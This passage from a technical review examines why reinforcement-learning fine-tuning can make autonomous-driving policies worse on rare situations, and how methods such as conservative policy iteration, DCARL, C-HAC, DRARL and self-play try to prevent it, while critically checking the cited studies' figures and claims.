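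One version of the original method used a single mixing share for all states, and the other used a separate share for each state. Metelli and colleagues added a third version, with a separate share for each action in each state. Separate shares suit rare cases well because the algorithm can adopt the candidate policy at the junction and keep the old policy behind the van. However, they require treating states individually, and the experiments were on small problems such as a chain of states and a simplified version of blackjack.

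*Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) reports that no version of conservative or safe policy iteration guarantees that every training step avoids lowering performance when the value function is approximated, for example by a neural network. *A Fast and Reliable Policy Improvement Algorithm* (2016) says that its own method and conservative policy iteration may both fail to improve a policy if the value estimates are very wrong. It suggests simulating more drives from the current state to make the estimates accurate, but this only helps if the simulated traffic is realistic.

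### Common cases change the weights that rare cases use

In a table with one entry per state, an update to one entry leaves the others alone. A network has no separate entries. If training on a common case c changes the weights by a small step η in proportion to an error δ, the network's output for a rare case r changes by approximately

η · δ · (g_c · g_r)

where g_c and g_r are the gradients, which describe how strongly each weight affects the output in each case, and the dot multiplies them weight by weight and adds up the results. If the two cases rely on the same weights, this sum can be large.

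For example, plastic bags may often blow across a road where solid debris is rare. If the network represents both partly as "object in lane", each update that lowers the estimated value of braking for a bag also lowers it for debris. Debris examples can correct this only when they appear in a training batch. If debris makes up one in 10,000 transitions (recorded steps), it appears in about one of every 157 batches of 64. If each of the other batches lowers the estimated value of braking for debris by 0.001, that estimate falls by about 0.16 before the next batch with debris, where debris is only one of the 64 examples.

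This sharing also lets a network apply what it has learned about one junction to another. That may explain why the left-turn policy's value estimates were close to the true values in a case that never occurred in training. Interference does harm when the network represents cases similarly but they need different actions.

Regional driving customs are a plausible example. Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically local-enhancement planner for large-scale autonomous driving*, argue that drivers in different places yield, merge and accept gaps differently, so fitting shared weights to one region can make driving worse in another. Their planner uses the same weights in all regions and stores a summary of local traffic in the map. The policy receives this summary as an extra input. In CARLA simulations of several regions, the planner was safer and more comfortable than the alternatives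 they tested. It is designed to do at least as well in every region as a policy without regional information, but this has not been proven.

### Forgetting during fine-tuning

*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) is a study of how catastrophic forgetting happens during fine-tuning. The researchers divide a task into "close" states, which the agent visits from the start, and "far" states, which it reaches only after doing well in the close ones. A starting policy may be good in the far states, but early fine-tuning takes place almost entirely in the close ones, so the agent may have lost that skill by the time it reaches the far states.

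This can happen in two ways. The starting policy may never have learned the close states, or it may copy an expert imperfectly and make small errors that keep it from getting far. A driving policy trained on human demonstrations resembles the second case. *OPTED* notes that such policies can degrade when they control the car, because errors compound and take the car into states that the demonstrations barely cover.

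Wołczyk and colleagues tested the second mechanism in NetHack, a game with many randomly generated levels. Their starting policy had learned from 115 billion steps recorded from an expert program. It scored just over 5,000 points but rarely left the first level. Ordinary fine-tuning made the policy worse, and it never recovered. Fine-tuning with a penalty for departing from the starting policy raised the score to more than 10,000.

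In Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with a sequence of rooms, researchers trained a policy on the part of the game from Room 7 onwards, then fine-tuned it on the whole game. Its success rate in Room 7 dropped considerably while it learned the earlier rooms. The rate began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent reached Room 7 again, but did not return to its original level.

In a third experiment, a simulated robot arm had to do four jobs in order, and the starting policy could already do the last two. With ordinary fine-tuning, the robot still learned about as slowly as one trained from scratch. In a separate analysis of one of the jobs, pushing an object around a wall, the success rate had fallen to zero after 100,000 steps, even though the policy still gave a high probability to some of the correct actions. Larger networks did not prevent the forgetting, though the largest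 tested had fewer than a billion parameters.

These results come from games and robot tasks, so the numbers don't carry over to cars. But the mechanism requires only shared weights and some states that training seldom visits, and driving has both. Recovery may be even harder in driving, because a rare traffic situation stays rare however well the car drives, whereas the game agent eventually spent a lot of time in Room 7.

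There is less direct evidence from driving. In *Skill-abstracting continual reinforcement learning for safe, efficient, and comfortable autonomous driving*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) say that data from ordinary situations can easily outweigh data from rare ones, and that this imbalance makes forgetting worse. They store each driving skill as a separate model so that learning one cannot overwrite another. In tests on following another vehicle, their system had 34.04% fewer potentially hazardous events than a standard reinforcement-learning method. The tests compared complete systems, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from less forgetting.

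### Ways to keep old skills

Wołczyk and colleagues compared four ways of preserving a starting policy's skills:

- Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to the weights that mattered most to the starting policy.
- Behavioural cloning, as they use it, keeps a store of earlier states and penalises the new policy for acting differently from the starting policy in them.
- Kickstarting applies the same penalty in the states that the new policy currently visits.
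- Episodic memory leaves old examples in the replay buffer, the store of recorded steps from which training draws its batches.

Kickstarting did best in NetHack but failed completely in the tasks where the starting policy had never learned the close states. Behavioural cloning did best in those tasks, and the robot completed all four jobs 80% of the time. NetHack also contains a box-pushing puzzle, Sokoban, deep in the dungeon. Kickstarting struggled to preserve this skill because the agent's early episodes never reached the puzzle, while behavioural cloning kept training on stored examples of it throughout. Stored examples would matter for a rare traffic situation for the same reason, since a penalty based on recent driving cannot protect a skill that the car did not need during that driving.

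All four methods preserve old behaviour, which gets in the way of improvement if the starting policy handles a rare case badly. Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to identify where the policy should stay the same. Stored examples also take up space, which Chen and colleagues consider the main drawback for driving, because a car makes a decision every second or even every tenth of a second. Earlier driving studies that they review used elastic weight consolidation instead, which needs no stored drives, but it did worse than behavioural cloning in all three of Wołczyk and colleagues' tests.

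Prioritised replay gives stored steps with larger errors a higher chance of being selected for training (Fenjiro and Benbrahim, 2019, *Optimal Combination of Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Self-driving Cars*). If the rare step from the earlier example has an error 50 times the typical one, and its chance of selection is proportional to its error, it appears in about 27% of batches instead of 0.6%.

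Replaying steps with large prediction errors more often is only a partial remedy. A large error may come from chance events that the network can't learn to predict. Standard implementations also update a step's priority only when they train on that step, so a rare step that the network once predicted well keeps its low priority even if the prediction later gets worse.

Methods that move from offline training on fixed data to online training on new drives often mix the old and new data. Wołczyk and colleagues describe several such methods but did not test them. One, by Ball and colleagues (2023), draws equally from old and new data, so a batch of 64 steps contains 32 old ones. A case that makes up one in 10,000 old steps and never occurs in the new ones then appears in about one batch in 313. If the algorithm instead sampled uniformly from all the data, and there were nine times as many new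 steps as old ones, the case would appear in about one batch in 1,560. Equal sampling therefore keeps old cases from becoming less frequent in batches as new data accumulates, but it doesn't make them more frequent than they were in the old data.

Kakade and Langford showed in a two-state example that learning in one state can reduce the chance of visiting the other from 20% to one in ten million, after which progress almost stops. They suggested starting some of the practice in states that the policy would seldom reach by itself. In a simulator, developers can start a drive behind the parked van as often as they like. But a policy trained on an artificial mix of situations may do worse on the real mix if its network cannot be good at both.

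Recent driving systems limit interference by leaving most of the network unchanged. *CRAFT* (2026) fine-tunes only the parts that score possible paths and freezes those that recognise objects and generate the paths. *CLEAR* (2026) learns corrections to the path and speed that an already trained driving model proposes. Both approaches protect the car's ability to perceive a rare object, but training on ordinary driving can still change how the trainable part responds to it.

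### Starting with an untrained value network

Fine-tuning can also lower performance within minutes, too soon for forgetting to be the cause. The critic is a network, separate from the policy network, that estimates values. Imitation training produces a policy but no critic, because demonstrations alone don't include rewards. If the critic starts from random weights, a competent policy initially learns from meaningless estimates.

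After each step, the algorithm computes an error

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and makes the action it just took more likely if δ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the true values are 0.597 before the step and 0.600 after it, with no reward in between. The correct δ is then zero, and the policy should stay as it is. If an untrained critic estimates 0.30 and 0.70 instead, δ is about +0.40, and the update reinforces an action that was no better than average. The error in V(s) is the same for every action in that state, so it averages out over many attempts. The error in V(s′) does not, because it favours whichever actions lead to states that the critic happens to overrate.

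*Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving via Real-Time Recurrent RL* (Lemmel, Resch and colleagues, 2026) reports a drop of this kind on a real 1:10-scale car that follows a line on the floor. The researchers first trained policies on about 500,000 camera frames from human drivers. They then updated the policy's weights after every time step for ten laps, with a person ready to intervene. Most of the models lost reward at first, then rose above their initial level. Lemmel and colleagues attribute the drop to the randomly initialised critic. This is plausible, but they do not report a comparison with a trained critic. In a simulated racing game, where the critic also started from random weights, the typical reward rose over ten laps for every type of network, so an untrained critic may not always cause a visible drop.

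They also disturbed the real car by shifting its steering by 0.1 radians, about 19% of its range, and in one run by letting sunlight into the laboratory. The cumulative rewards per lap for one type of network were:

| Disturbance | Last lap before | First full lap after | Best lap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 1,901 | −4,854 | −1,708 |
| Steering | 2,418 | −2,376 | −1,064 |
| Steering and sunlight | 1,779 | −1,307 | −938 |

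Here the disturbance caused the initial drop in reward, and learning recovered part of it. The paper describes the recovery as reaching "levels comparable to the initial rewards", but the table contradicts this, since even the best laps afterwards have negative rewards. The figures also include no run with learning switched off, so they cannot show how the car would have done without it.

One precaution is to train the critic for a while before letting it change the policy. Lemmel and colleagues tried a milder version, in which the policy's learning rate starts at zero and rises over the first few thousand steps. In their final settings, the policy learns ten times more slowly than the critic, and there is a small penalty for moving the policy's weights away from their starting values. A warm-up helps the critic in situations that come up during that period, but in a rare case the critic's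 estimates may still be close to random when the policy starts to change.

### Learning from demonstrations, then losing ground

Fenjiro and Benbrahim wrote in 2019 that reinforcement learning "does not always improve the skills learned from expert demonstrations". This was the starting point of their paper, not the result of a controlled experiment. They suggest three likely causes: too much exploration, demonstrations that contain many near-identical situations, and a mismatch between the situations in the demonstrations and those the learning agent encounters. The performance difference lemma describes the last of these problems.

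Their remedy uses two copies of the policy. One explores and learns while the other serves as a reference, and both drive in identical simulated environments. At regular intervals, the explorer replaces the reference if the difference between their total rewards is below a threshold. The resulting policy outperformed both imitation and ordinary reinforcement learning in a simple racing game and in CARLA.

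As stated, the rule uses the absolute difference, so it rejects an explorer that is much better as well as one that is much worse. Small losses can also accumulate, because each accepted explorer becomes the new reference. With a threshold of 5, for example, a policy with a reward of 100 could lose 4 points in each of four accepted updates and end up at 84. Comparing every explorer with the original starting policy would prevent this gradual decline in total reward.

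## What road trials and road data show

Researchers can let a policy deteriorate in a simulator and measure how much worse it gets. Doing this in traffic would endanger other people, so evidence from real cars is scarcer and harder to interpret. Studies described as "real-world" also use different set-ups. In some, the car learns while it drives on a road. In others, it drives on a road with a policy already trained elsewhere. Some studies put no car on the road and instead replay recordings of real traffic in a simulator.

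Only a trial in which a car learns on the road can show directly that such learning made its driving worse. The small line-following car that lost reward in its first laps learned in the physical world, but on a laboratory floor with no traffic.

### DCARL and the Winter Olympics

*Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning*, the source of the warning that more data does not always help, describes a method called dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning (DCARL). A team from Tsinghua University in Beijing developed the method and tested it in simulations and on the road in an experimental vehicle.

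DCARL grew out of a simpler design that Cao and colleagues proposed in 2021, which runs a learned policy alongside a rule-based one. The learned policy intervenes only if the rule-based policy seems to have difficulty and confidence in the learned policy is high, so even a poorly trained policy can be useful in the situations it handles well. DCARL keeps the idea of a default policy but improves continuously, using data the car collects as it drives instead of a long period of training beforehand.

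The rule for continuous improvement relies on what the team calls the worst confidence value. A worst-case rule is a form of pessimism that rates a policy by the lowest success rate its data still makes plausible. In an invented example, the default policy succeeds in 80% of encounters of one kind. A learned policy with 9 successes in 10 has a rough 95% lower limit of 74%, so the default policy keeps control. With 45 successes in 50, the limit is 83%, and the learned policy can take over.

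This protects the car against driving worse than its default policy, but protecting it against driving worse than its own previous version is harder. Suppose the current policy has succeeded in 27 of 30 encounters and a candidate in 340 of 400, and that these shares, 90% and 85%, are the true success rates. The lower limits are 81% for the current policy and 82% for the candidate. A rule that chooses the policy with the higher limit installs the candidate, and the success rate falls by five percentage points even though the lower limit has risen. A rule could prevent this by requiring the candidate's lower limit to exceed the highest plausible rate for the current policy. Here that is 99%, so hardly any candidate would qualify until the current policy had more encounters on record. A rising lower limit is therefore not enough to fulfil DCARL's promise that more training always improves or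 maintains actual performance.

According to the abstract, DCARL worked as promised "in various cases" and never performed worse than the default policy. Neither result measures how much performance an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent would have lost.

One supplementary video shows results from the running vehicle, and another shows DCARL compared with a "classical value-based RL agent". Nothing in the abstract or the video descriptions indicates that the value-based agent drove the real car. They are therefore evidence that DCARL worked on the road, but not that standard reinforcement learning made a real car drive worse. The team has published its source code and the data for all three experiments, so others can repeat the comparison.

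DCARL's own driving cannot fill this gap. If the system hands control to the default policy whenever its confidence is low, the car never carries out the learned policy's worst decisions. The trial should therefore be safe whether the learned policy on its own is nearly as good as the default or far more dangerous.

The Winter Olympics demonstration leaves similar questions open. According to the abstract, the team demonstrated and evaluated the technology on the vehicle at the 2022 Games in Beijing. Xinhua, China's state news agency, quotes two members of the team in *Chinese scientists develop new method to guarantee self-driving safety*. Cao Zhong said that performance kept improving as mileage and data volume grew. Yang Diange, who led the team, said that vehicles at the Games had used the technology and that large-scale verification on open roads was still to come.

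Neither account gives the distance driven, the number of times a person took over, or the number of rare situations that came up. Both describe a car that can learn from its own driving, but not whether it updated its policy during the Games or used a fixed one trained beforehand. In a short demonstration, a case that makes up one in 10,000 encounters may not occur at all.

### Learning on campus roads

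In *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a vehicle on Tianjin University's campus roads. In the first stage of their method, C-HAC, a person watches the vehicle drive and takes over when it makes a mistake. The software assigns +1 to the person's action and −1 to the action the policy had proposed, then passes these values back to earlier steps without using any reward. In the second stage, a copy of this human-guided policy trains further with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the vehicle switches between the copy and the original.

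The campus vehicle, which had lidar, cameras and radar, trained on one route among pedestrians, bicycles and cars. An operator could take over at any time. Training lasted 100,000 steps at ten decisions a second, or about two and three-quarter hours, although the paper gives the time as roughly two hours. The vehicle then completed the whole training route, turning left around a pedestrian and stopping for another who was crossing. Using what it had learned on that route, it drove a second one, where it steered around an obstacle, passed a stationary vehicle and got through an intersection with heavy traffic.

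The vehicle learned on a real road, but Li and colleagues describe no standard agent or fixed baseline on the same routes, and they don't report how often the operator intervened. We therefore don't know whether it drove better or worse than any alternative. They also define a reward for their simulations but not for the campus, so it is unclear whether the vehicle went through the second stage there. If it learned only from the operator's corrections, the trial did not include the kind of training that could have degraded the human-guided policy.

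### What happened when the rewards were switched on

Li and colleagues did measure a loss relative to the starting policy in simulation. They used MetaDrive, a driving simulator that assembles roads from pieces such as ramps, roundabouts and intersections. The first stage of training took about an hour and 50,000 steps, 15,000 of which a person supplied. The resulting policy reached its destination in 83% of test drives and became the starting policy for the second stage.

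In the second stage, C-HAC calculates how confident it is that the self-learning copy's action is better than the human-guided policy's action:

P(Q_r > Q_g) = 1 − Φ( (Q_g − Q_r) / √(σ_r² + σ_g²) )

Q_r and Q_g are the predicted returns of the self-learning and human-guided actions, σ_r and σ_g are the standard deviations of those returns, and Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability under the normal distribution. The self-learning policy acts only if the resulting confidence exceeds 1 − δ, which is 85% at the setting δ = 0.15. If Q_r is 310, Q_g is 300 and both standard deviations are 10, the confidence is 76% and the human-guided policy stays in control. If Q_r were 320 instead, the confidence would be 92% and the self-learning policy would act.

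Li and colleagues compared the full system with two reduced versions. One had no switching, so the policy trained for reward after the first stage, and its performance fell by 70%. The other switched to whichever action had the higher predicted return, however small the difference, and its performance fell by 50%. The full system's performance fell by 20%.

The full system's loss was temporary, and it ended up better than it started. After a total of a million steps, its success rate was 91%, its average return had risen from 353 to 393, and its crashes per drive had fallen from 0.31 to 0.16. A developer who stopped training during the dip would have had a worse policy than the one at the start. The percentages for the two reduced versions show only how far they fell, not whether they later recovered.

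Li and colleagues warn that adding a reward after learning from a person can degrade a policy because the reward may not match human preferences. This mismatch does not explain the drop in these figures well, because the researchers measured performance by the reward collected in test drives, and the second stage trains the policy to collect that same reward. If the policy were simply pursuing the reward at the expense of human preferences, its reward should have gone up. The mismatch could still explain why the car stops driving like its teacher.

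Errors in the value estimates are a more likely cause. The first stage mostly produces data about the human-guided policy's actions, so the critic, the network that predicts returns, has to extrapolate when the copy begins to choose other actions. The 20-point difference between the two reduced versions fits this account, since switching prevents the car from taking some of the badly estimated actions. An untrained critic, the suspected cause in the experiment with the small car, is a less obvious explanation here because the critic learns throughout the first stage, and the second stage starts only once its average standard deviation is low enough. Other causes, such as a change in the states the policy visits, remain possible.

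The confidence formula is also less reliable in rare cases. Its standard deviations measure how much returns vary, including variation due to traffic, not how little data the network has seen. In a situation that was absent from training, the network can predict the wrong return with a small standard deviation, and the formula then assigns that prediction high confidence. A stricter threshold would not reliably solve this. In the left-turn experiment, Zhou and colleagues instead compare several separately trained networks and count training examples.

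Li and colleagues offer a mathematical guarantee as well. If π_b is the combined policy and π_g the human-guided one, their theorem states

J(π_b) ≥ J(π_g) − (1 − β) · √2 · σ_max · Φ⁻¹(δ) / (1 − γ)

where β measures how often the human-guided policy is in control, and σ_max is an upper limit on the standard deviations. For δ = 0.15, Φ⁻¹(δ) is about −1.04, so the formula subtracts a negative number. It thus promises that the combined policy will beat the human-guided one, by an amount that grows with σ_max. This cannot be right in general. An upper limit stays valid if someone raises it, so anyone could make the promised gain as large as they liked by choosing a higher limit. The proof also treats the predicted returns as if they were the true ones. The simulated results are more informative than the theorem, and they include a 20% loss.

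They also help explain why nobody runs the unprotected version in traffic. Even with a person supervising, the first stage averaged about 36 collisions, and the second stage added about 140 over the next 950,000 steps. Standard methods that started without demonstrations did far worse. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, had about 8,900 collisions during a million training steps, and PPO had about 45,000. These collisions don't show a policy getting worse, but a road trial to measure how badly an unprotected learner can drive would have to allow collisions.

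### Learning from a single takeover

Recordings from the road are a safer source of evidence. When a human takes over from the automated system, which is called a disengagement, developers can see from the car's log what happened in the seconds before. They can then rebuild the scene in a simulator and train the policy on it without putting anyone at risk.

Disengagements are rare for any one car. *DRARL* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of 47,000 km between disengagements in the United States, which would take a car driving 200 km a day almost eight months to cover. A fleet of a thousand such cars would record about four disengagements a day, but many of them could still be the only example of their kind.

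*Autonomous Driving Policy Continual Learning With One-Shot Disengagement Case* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2022) addresses learning from one example. Suppose a cyclist rushes across a junction and the safety driver brakes. If the simulator replays the log, the cyclist follows the same path at the same speed whatever the car does. The policy can learn to time its pass around that cyclist and still hit one who arrives half a second later. A simulated cyclist who reacts to the car would provide more variety, but might slow down and never create the danger.

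Cao and colleagues' method starts with the recorded movements of other road users, then switches to interactive models of them. Switching too early may remove the dangerous behaviour, while switching too late may let the policy memorise the recording. They tested the method on disengagement data from an autonomous vehicle on open roads and report that the agent learned to handle both the original case and similar ones. Because the additional training took place in an imagined environment, the result shows that a single recording can help a policy in simulation, but not how the updated policy drives on the road.

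### Rebuilding robotaxi disengagements

*DRARL* continues this work with a method for finding out what went wrong before each takeover. Zhou and colleagues analysed 2,843 disengagements from robotaxis in Beijing and Guangzhou, sorted them into four types, and rebuilt representative cases in the CARLA simulator.

Researchers give three reasons why training directly on disengagement logs does not consistently improve a policy. The mistake may have happened well before the person took over. The logs may contain too few examples. And some takeovers have nothing to do with the policy, as when the driver feels like steering for a while or the perception system misses an obstacle.

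The method looks for behaviour by nearby road users that was out of distribution, meaning unlike the agent's earlier experience. A network trained on the agent's past drives generates 1,000 possible positions for each road user one second later. The software uses these to estimate how probable the actual position was, and marks the behaviour as out of distribution if the probability is below 0.01%. For each road user, it searches the recording for the first such moment before the takeover. If it finds no such moment for any road user, it treats the takeover as casual and does no training.

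This method uses rarity to judge whether the policy is at fault. That works for a pedestrian who looks likely to yield and suddenly speeds up, but less well for situations that are difficult but common. If the policy mishandles a left turn through dense, ordinary traffic, every movement around it may look familiar, and the method would discard the failure as casual.

Zhou and colleagues also tested how often the method finds a cause when there is none. They treated 2,400 frames of normal driving as casual disengagements, and the method correctly found no cause in 92.5% of them. Ignoring objects more than 20 metres away raised this to 99.7%. But a real recording contains many frames, and one false alarm is enough to start unnecessary training, so the error rate per disengagement could be higher than the rate per frame.

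The driving tests used 100 rebuilt cases in which a cyclist or pedestrian rushes across a junction, and 100 in which another vehicle overtakes and cuts in sharply. The agents trained on fewer than 5% of the cases of each type and were tested on all of them. The SAC agent learned by replaying the logs directly. A second agent used the same procedure as DRARL but picked the start of the problem at random. The percentage of cases in which an agent got stuck is calculated by subtracting the pass and collision percentages from 100%.

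| Test cases | Training method | Passed | Collided | Got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist or pedestrian | SAC on the logs | 55% | 45% | 0% |
| Cyclist or pedestrian | Random starting moment | 49% | 12% | 39% |
| Cyclist or pedestrian | DRARL | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Vehicle cutting in | SAC on the logs | 58% | 42% | 0% |
| Vehicle cutting in | Random starting moment | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| Vehicle cutting in | DRARL | 81% | 6% | 13% |

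With 100 test cases, the typical error in SAC's pass rate is about 5 percentage points, so the gap of more than 20 points between SAC and DRARL is unlikely to be due to the particular cases tested. The smaller gap between SAC and the random-start agent could be due to chance in which cases were tested. In the cyclist and pedestrian cases, all of SAC's failures were collisions, while the random-start agent mostly failed by standing still.

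SAC's 55% shows only that it did worse than another way of using the same recordings. It doesn't show whether training on road data made the policy worse, because the table of results has no entry for the policy before the additional training. SAC would have improved a policy that passed 40% of the cases and damaged one that passed 70%.

Zhou and colleagues also tried four fixed starting moments for training. When training began at the takeover itself, the policy barely improved over the starting policy. By then the mistake had usually already happened. This result doesn't show that training made the policy worse. Starting earlier helped, but only up to a point, and DRARL did better than all four fixed moments.

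The starting policy was also different from the software that was driving the robotaxis when people took over. Zhou and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning in CARLA, on the same map as the tests and with randomly placed vehicles and pedestrians. A scene that was hard for a robotaxi may therefore be easy for this policy, or the reverse. The recordings make the test scenes more realistic, but the pass rates are for a simulated driver, not a deployed one.

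The tests by Zhou and colleagues also cover a narrow set of situations. They sensibly include checks for excessive caution, in which a pedestrian speeds up only slightly or a neighbouring vehicle moves a little within its lane. A policy that learned to stop for every cyclist would fail these checks. But an updated policy could pass all of them and still drive worse on a roundabout or a motorway slip road if the new training caused forgetting. To detect this, the researchers would have to run both policies through a broad set of drives that the old one could handle.

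### When a fleet drives worse after an update

A deployed fleet could provide much more evidence than a single research car. If thousands of cars receive new software and begin braking for no reason at junctions they used to cross smoothly, that is a regression, but it does not reveal the cause. The update may have changed object recognition, maps and hand-written rules as well as the driving policy, and the new policy may have been trained by imitation alone. Such a regression is evidence about reinforcement learning only if the manufacturer discloses that it used reinforcement learning, and the evidence is much stronger if nothing else changed.

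Updates made without reinforcement learning can cause similar problems. Cao and colleagues point out that adjusting a policy by hand or adding a rule to fix one disengagement may conflict with other driving functions. For example, an engineer who makes the car more careful around parked vans may also make it stop for vans that are about to pull away.

The number of disengagements can also mislead. Suppose drivers took over 100 times in a million kilometres before an update, 60 times because the policy had made a mistake and 40 times for reasons of their own (casual takeovers). After the update, they again take over 100 times in the same distance, but 75 of these are policy mistakes and only 25 are casual, because drivers have grown used to the system. The policy now makes 25% more mistakes, although the total hasn't changed. The total could also rise while the policy improves, if a new group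 of nervous drivers joins the fleet. A manufacturer therefore needs to sort both versions' takeovers by cause, in the same way, before comparing them. DRARL's test of whether the policy was at fault would be risky for this purpose if it used each version's own driving history, since a takeover for the same cyclist could count as a policy failure for one version and as casual for the other.

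## When reinforcement learning beats its starting policy in hard cases

Reinforcement learning can also make a policy much better in hard situations. But only a few of the studies that report such gains compare the new policy with the starting policy. Most compare it with one that was trained separately.

### Imitation with a safety reward

The 2022 Waymo study *Imitation Is Not Enough* trained one policy towards two goals at once:

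maximise E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ] + λ · E_logs[ log π(a | s) ]

The training objective has two parts. The first is the expected return, and the second, weighted by λ, grows as the policy gives more probability to the actions that human drivers took in the logs. The reward covers only safety. It is zero while the car stays at least a metre from other vehicles and from the edge of the road, and negative when it gets closer. The policy therefore learns ordinary driving from the logs, and the reward has most of the influence in situations that the logs barely cover. Training alternated eight reinforcement-learning updates with one imitation update, so reinforcement learning did not start from a finished imitation policy.

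The data came from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. The researchers ranked segments by predicted difficulty and built test sets from the hardest 1%, 10% and 50%, plus a set of 10,000 unselected segments. They compared the combination with three alternatives. Behavioural cloning copies the recorded actions. MGAIL, a stronger form of imitation, trains in the simulator until its drives are hard to tell from human ones. SAC learns from the reward alone.

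The table shows the percentage of segments in which the car had a collision or left the road, for policies trained on the hardest 10% of the data. The last row shows the distance covered along the route relative to the human driver's.

| Test segments | Behavioural cloning | MGAIL | SAC (reward only) | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest 1% | 5.79% | 4.21% | 4.33% | 2.59% |
| Hardest 10% | 3.45% | 2.57% | 4.11% | 2.01% |
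| Hardest 50% | 2.71% | 2.20% | 3.66% | 1.76% |
| Unselected | 3.64% | 2.45% | 5.60% | 2.81% |
| Route progress, unselected | 98% | 97% | 71% | 88% |

In the hardest 1%, the combination failed 38% less often than MGAIL and 40% less often than SAC. SAC beat behavioural cloning there but did worse on the other three sets.

The combination lost its lead on the unselected segments. In the table, its gap to MGAIL there is within the variation between training runs, but when both were trained on all the data, the combination failed in 3.35% of unselected segments and MGAIL in 2.48%. The combination probably does worse than MGAIL on the easier half. If half the unselected segments resemble the hardest-50% set, the table implies failure rates on the other half of about 3.9% for the combination (2 × 2.81 − 1.76) and 2.7% for MGAIL. This estimate is rough because the graded sets come from a different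 recording period.

The combination also covered less distance than either imitation policy, as expected when the reward ignores progress. Adding a small progress reward recovered much of the distance without a major loss of safety.

Real drivers would probably have avoided some of the collisions. The other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and could not brake for a car that drove differently from the original. In a sample of 40 failures by each policy, this mismatch accounted for 15 of the combination's and 6 of MGAIL's. But another seven of the combination's failures came from straying into the wrong lane, which MGAIL never did in the sample.

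The hardest 1% of segments are also not rare, since the training data contained 40,000 of them. The study is good evidence that reinforcement learning helps in difficult cases with plenty of data, but it doesn't show what happens in cases with three examples or none.

### Choosing which recordings to train on

Selecting difficult data can help even without reinforcement learning. In *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, the source of Waymo's difficulty scores, an imitation planner trained on a random tenth of the data failed about as often as one trained on all of it (3.28% and 3.33%). Training only on the hardest tenth lowered the overall failure rate to 3.10% and helped most in hard segments. In easy segments, however, the planner did the same or worse, especially at following the route and staying on the road. The lowest overall failure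 rate, 2.92%, came from starting with an even mix and gradually shifting towards harder segments.

*Mining the Long Tail* (Guillen-Perez, 2025) compared six rules for selecting training data in reinforcement learning from fixed logs. The agents learned from over 100,000 recorded Waymo scenarios using Conservative Q-Learning, the pessimistic method mentioned earlier. Two rules favoured data with signs of danger, such as hard braking or converging paths. Two favoured data on which five small imitation models predicted different actions, and two favoured data in which the human driver did something unusual. In each pair, one rule scored single moments and the other scored whole scenarios.

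The agent trained on uniformly sampled data collided in 16.0% of test scenarios. With an imitation term that faded out early in training, it collided in 14.0%. This is the fairer baseline, because the agents trained on selected data seem to have used the term too. Selecting moments where the small models disagreed lowered the collision rate to 5.5% and raised the success rate from 64.5% to 81%. All six selection rules reduced collisions, but the agent trained with the rule that scored whole scenarios by signs of danger left the road slightly more often than the baseline agent (25.5% against 24.0%).

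Every rate in these results is a multiple of half a percentage point, which would be expected with 200 test scenarios but unlikely with the stated 1,000, unless the figures were rounded. Even with 200 scenarios, the drop from 14.0% to 5.5% is unlikely to be due to chance. The lead over the next-best rule, at 6.5%, is too small to mean much with either number of scenarios. The results are averages over all scenarios, so they can't show whether some kinds of scenario got worse.

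### Self-play

In self-play, many or all of the moving vehicles in a simulation use the same policy and learn together. *TerraZero* (2026) calls this an automatic curriculum because the traffic drives better as the policy improves. The network usually starts from random weights rather than a working policy.

The largest demonstration is Gigaflow, described in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025). Its policy learned from 1.6 billion km of simulated driving and no human data. According to the paper's abstract, the policy beat the previous best results on three driving benchmarks, including one built from recorded traffic, and averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents in its own simulation. A situation that occurs once every million kilometres comes up about 1,600 times in 1.6 billion km, if the simulator can produce it.

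Gigaflow also focuses training on steps where the choice of action matters. According to *Does self play RL solve self driving*, an article by the machine-learning software company Weights & Biases, training discards up to 80% of recorded steps because their advantage is close to zero. On an empty road, for instance, one action is often about as good as another.

In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) trained a much smaller network for 24 hours on a single graphics processor. In 10,000 unseen Waymo scenarios, 99.8% of its vehicles reached their goals, 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road. But each scenario lasts only nine seconds, in which a car at 40 km/h travels 100 metres, so an incident in 0.75% of scenarios means about one every 13 km. The paper estimates roughly one crash per 10 km and cites a human rate of one per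 24,800 km in San Francisco.

A little human data can help self-play when the simulation has little variety. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) tested policies in traffic controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a standard formula for following the vehicle ahead. With 100 training maps, adding 30 minutes of human driving lowered the rate of at-fault collisions from 28.9% to 16.8%, while adding three hours lowered it only to 21.8%. With 10,000 maps and no human data, the rate was 3.2%, so adding variety to the simulation helped more than adding human data.

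### Improving a policy that already drives

A few studies do start with a working policy. In *Self-Improving Safety Performance of Reinforcement Learning Based Driving with Black-Box Verification Algorithms*, Dagdanov, Durmus and Ure (2022) trained a car to follow another vehicle on a straight road. After each round of training, a search program looked for starting speeds and distances that led to near-collisions and stored them in a library. The next round continued training the same network, with half of the scenarios drawn from the library, mostly from recent rounds, and the other half ordinary. This significantly reduced collisions. Including ordinary scenarios is a sensible precaution against forgetting, but the policy had little to forget because it only had to follow one car on a straight road.

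Cornelisse and colleagues report that a few minutes of fine-tuning brought their agents close to perfect performance in unfamiliar scenes, though the agents could still have forgotten how to handle some of the original ones. In simulation, the C-HAC policy also got worse temporarily but ended up better than the human-guided policy it started from.

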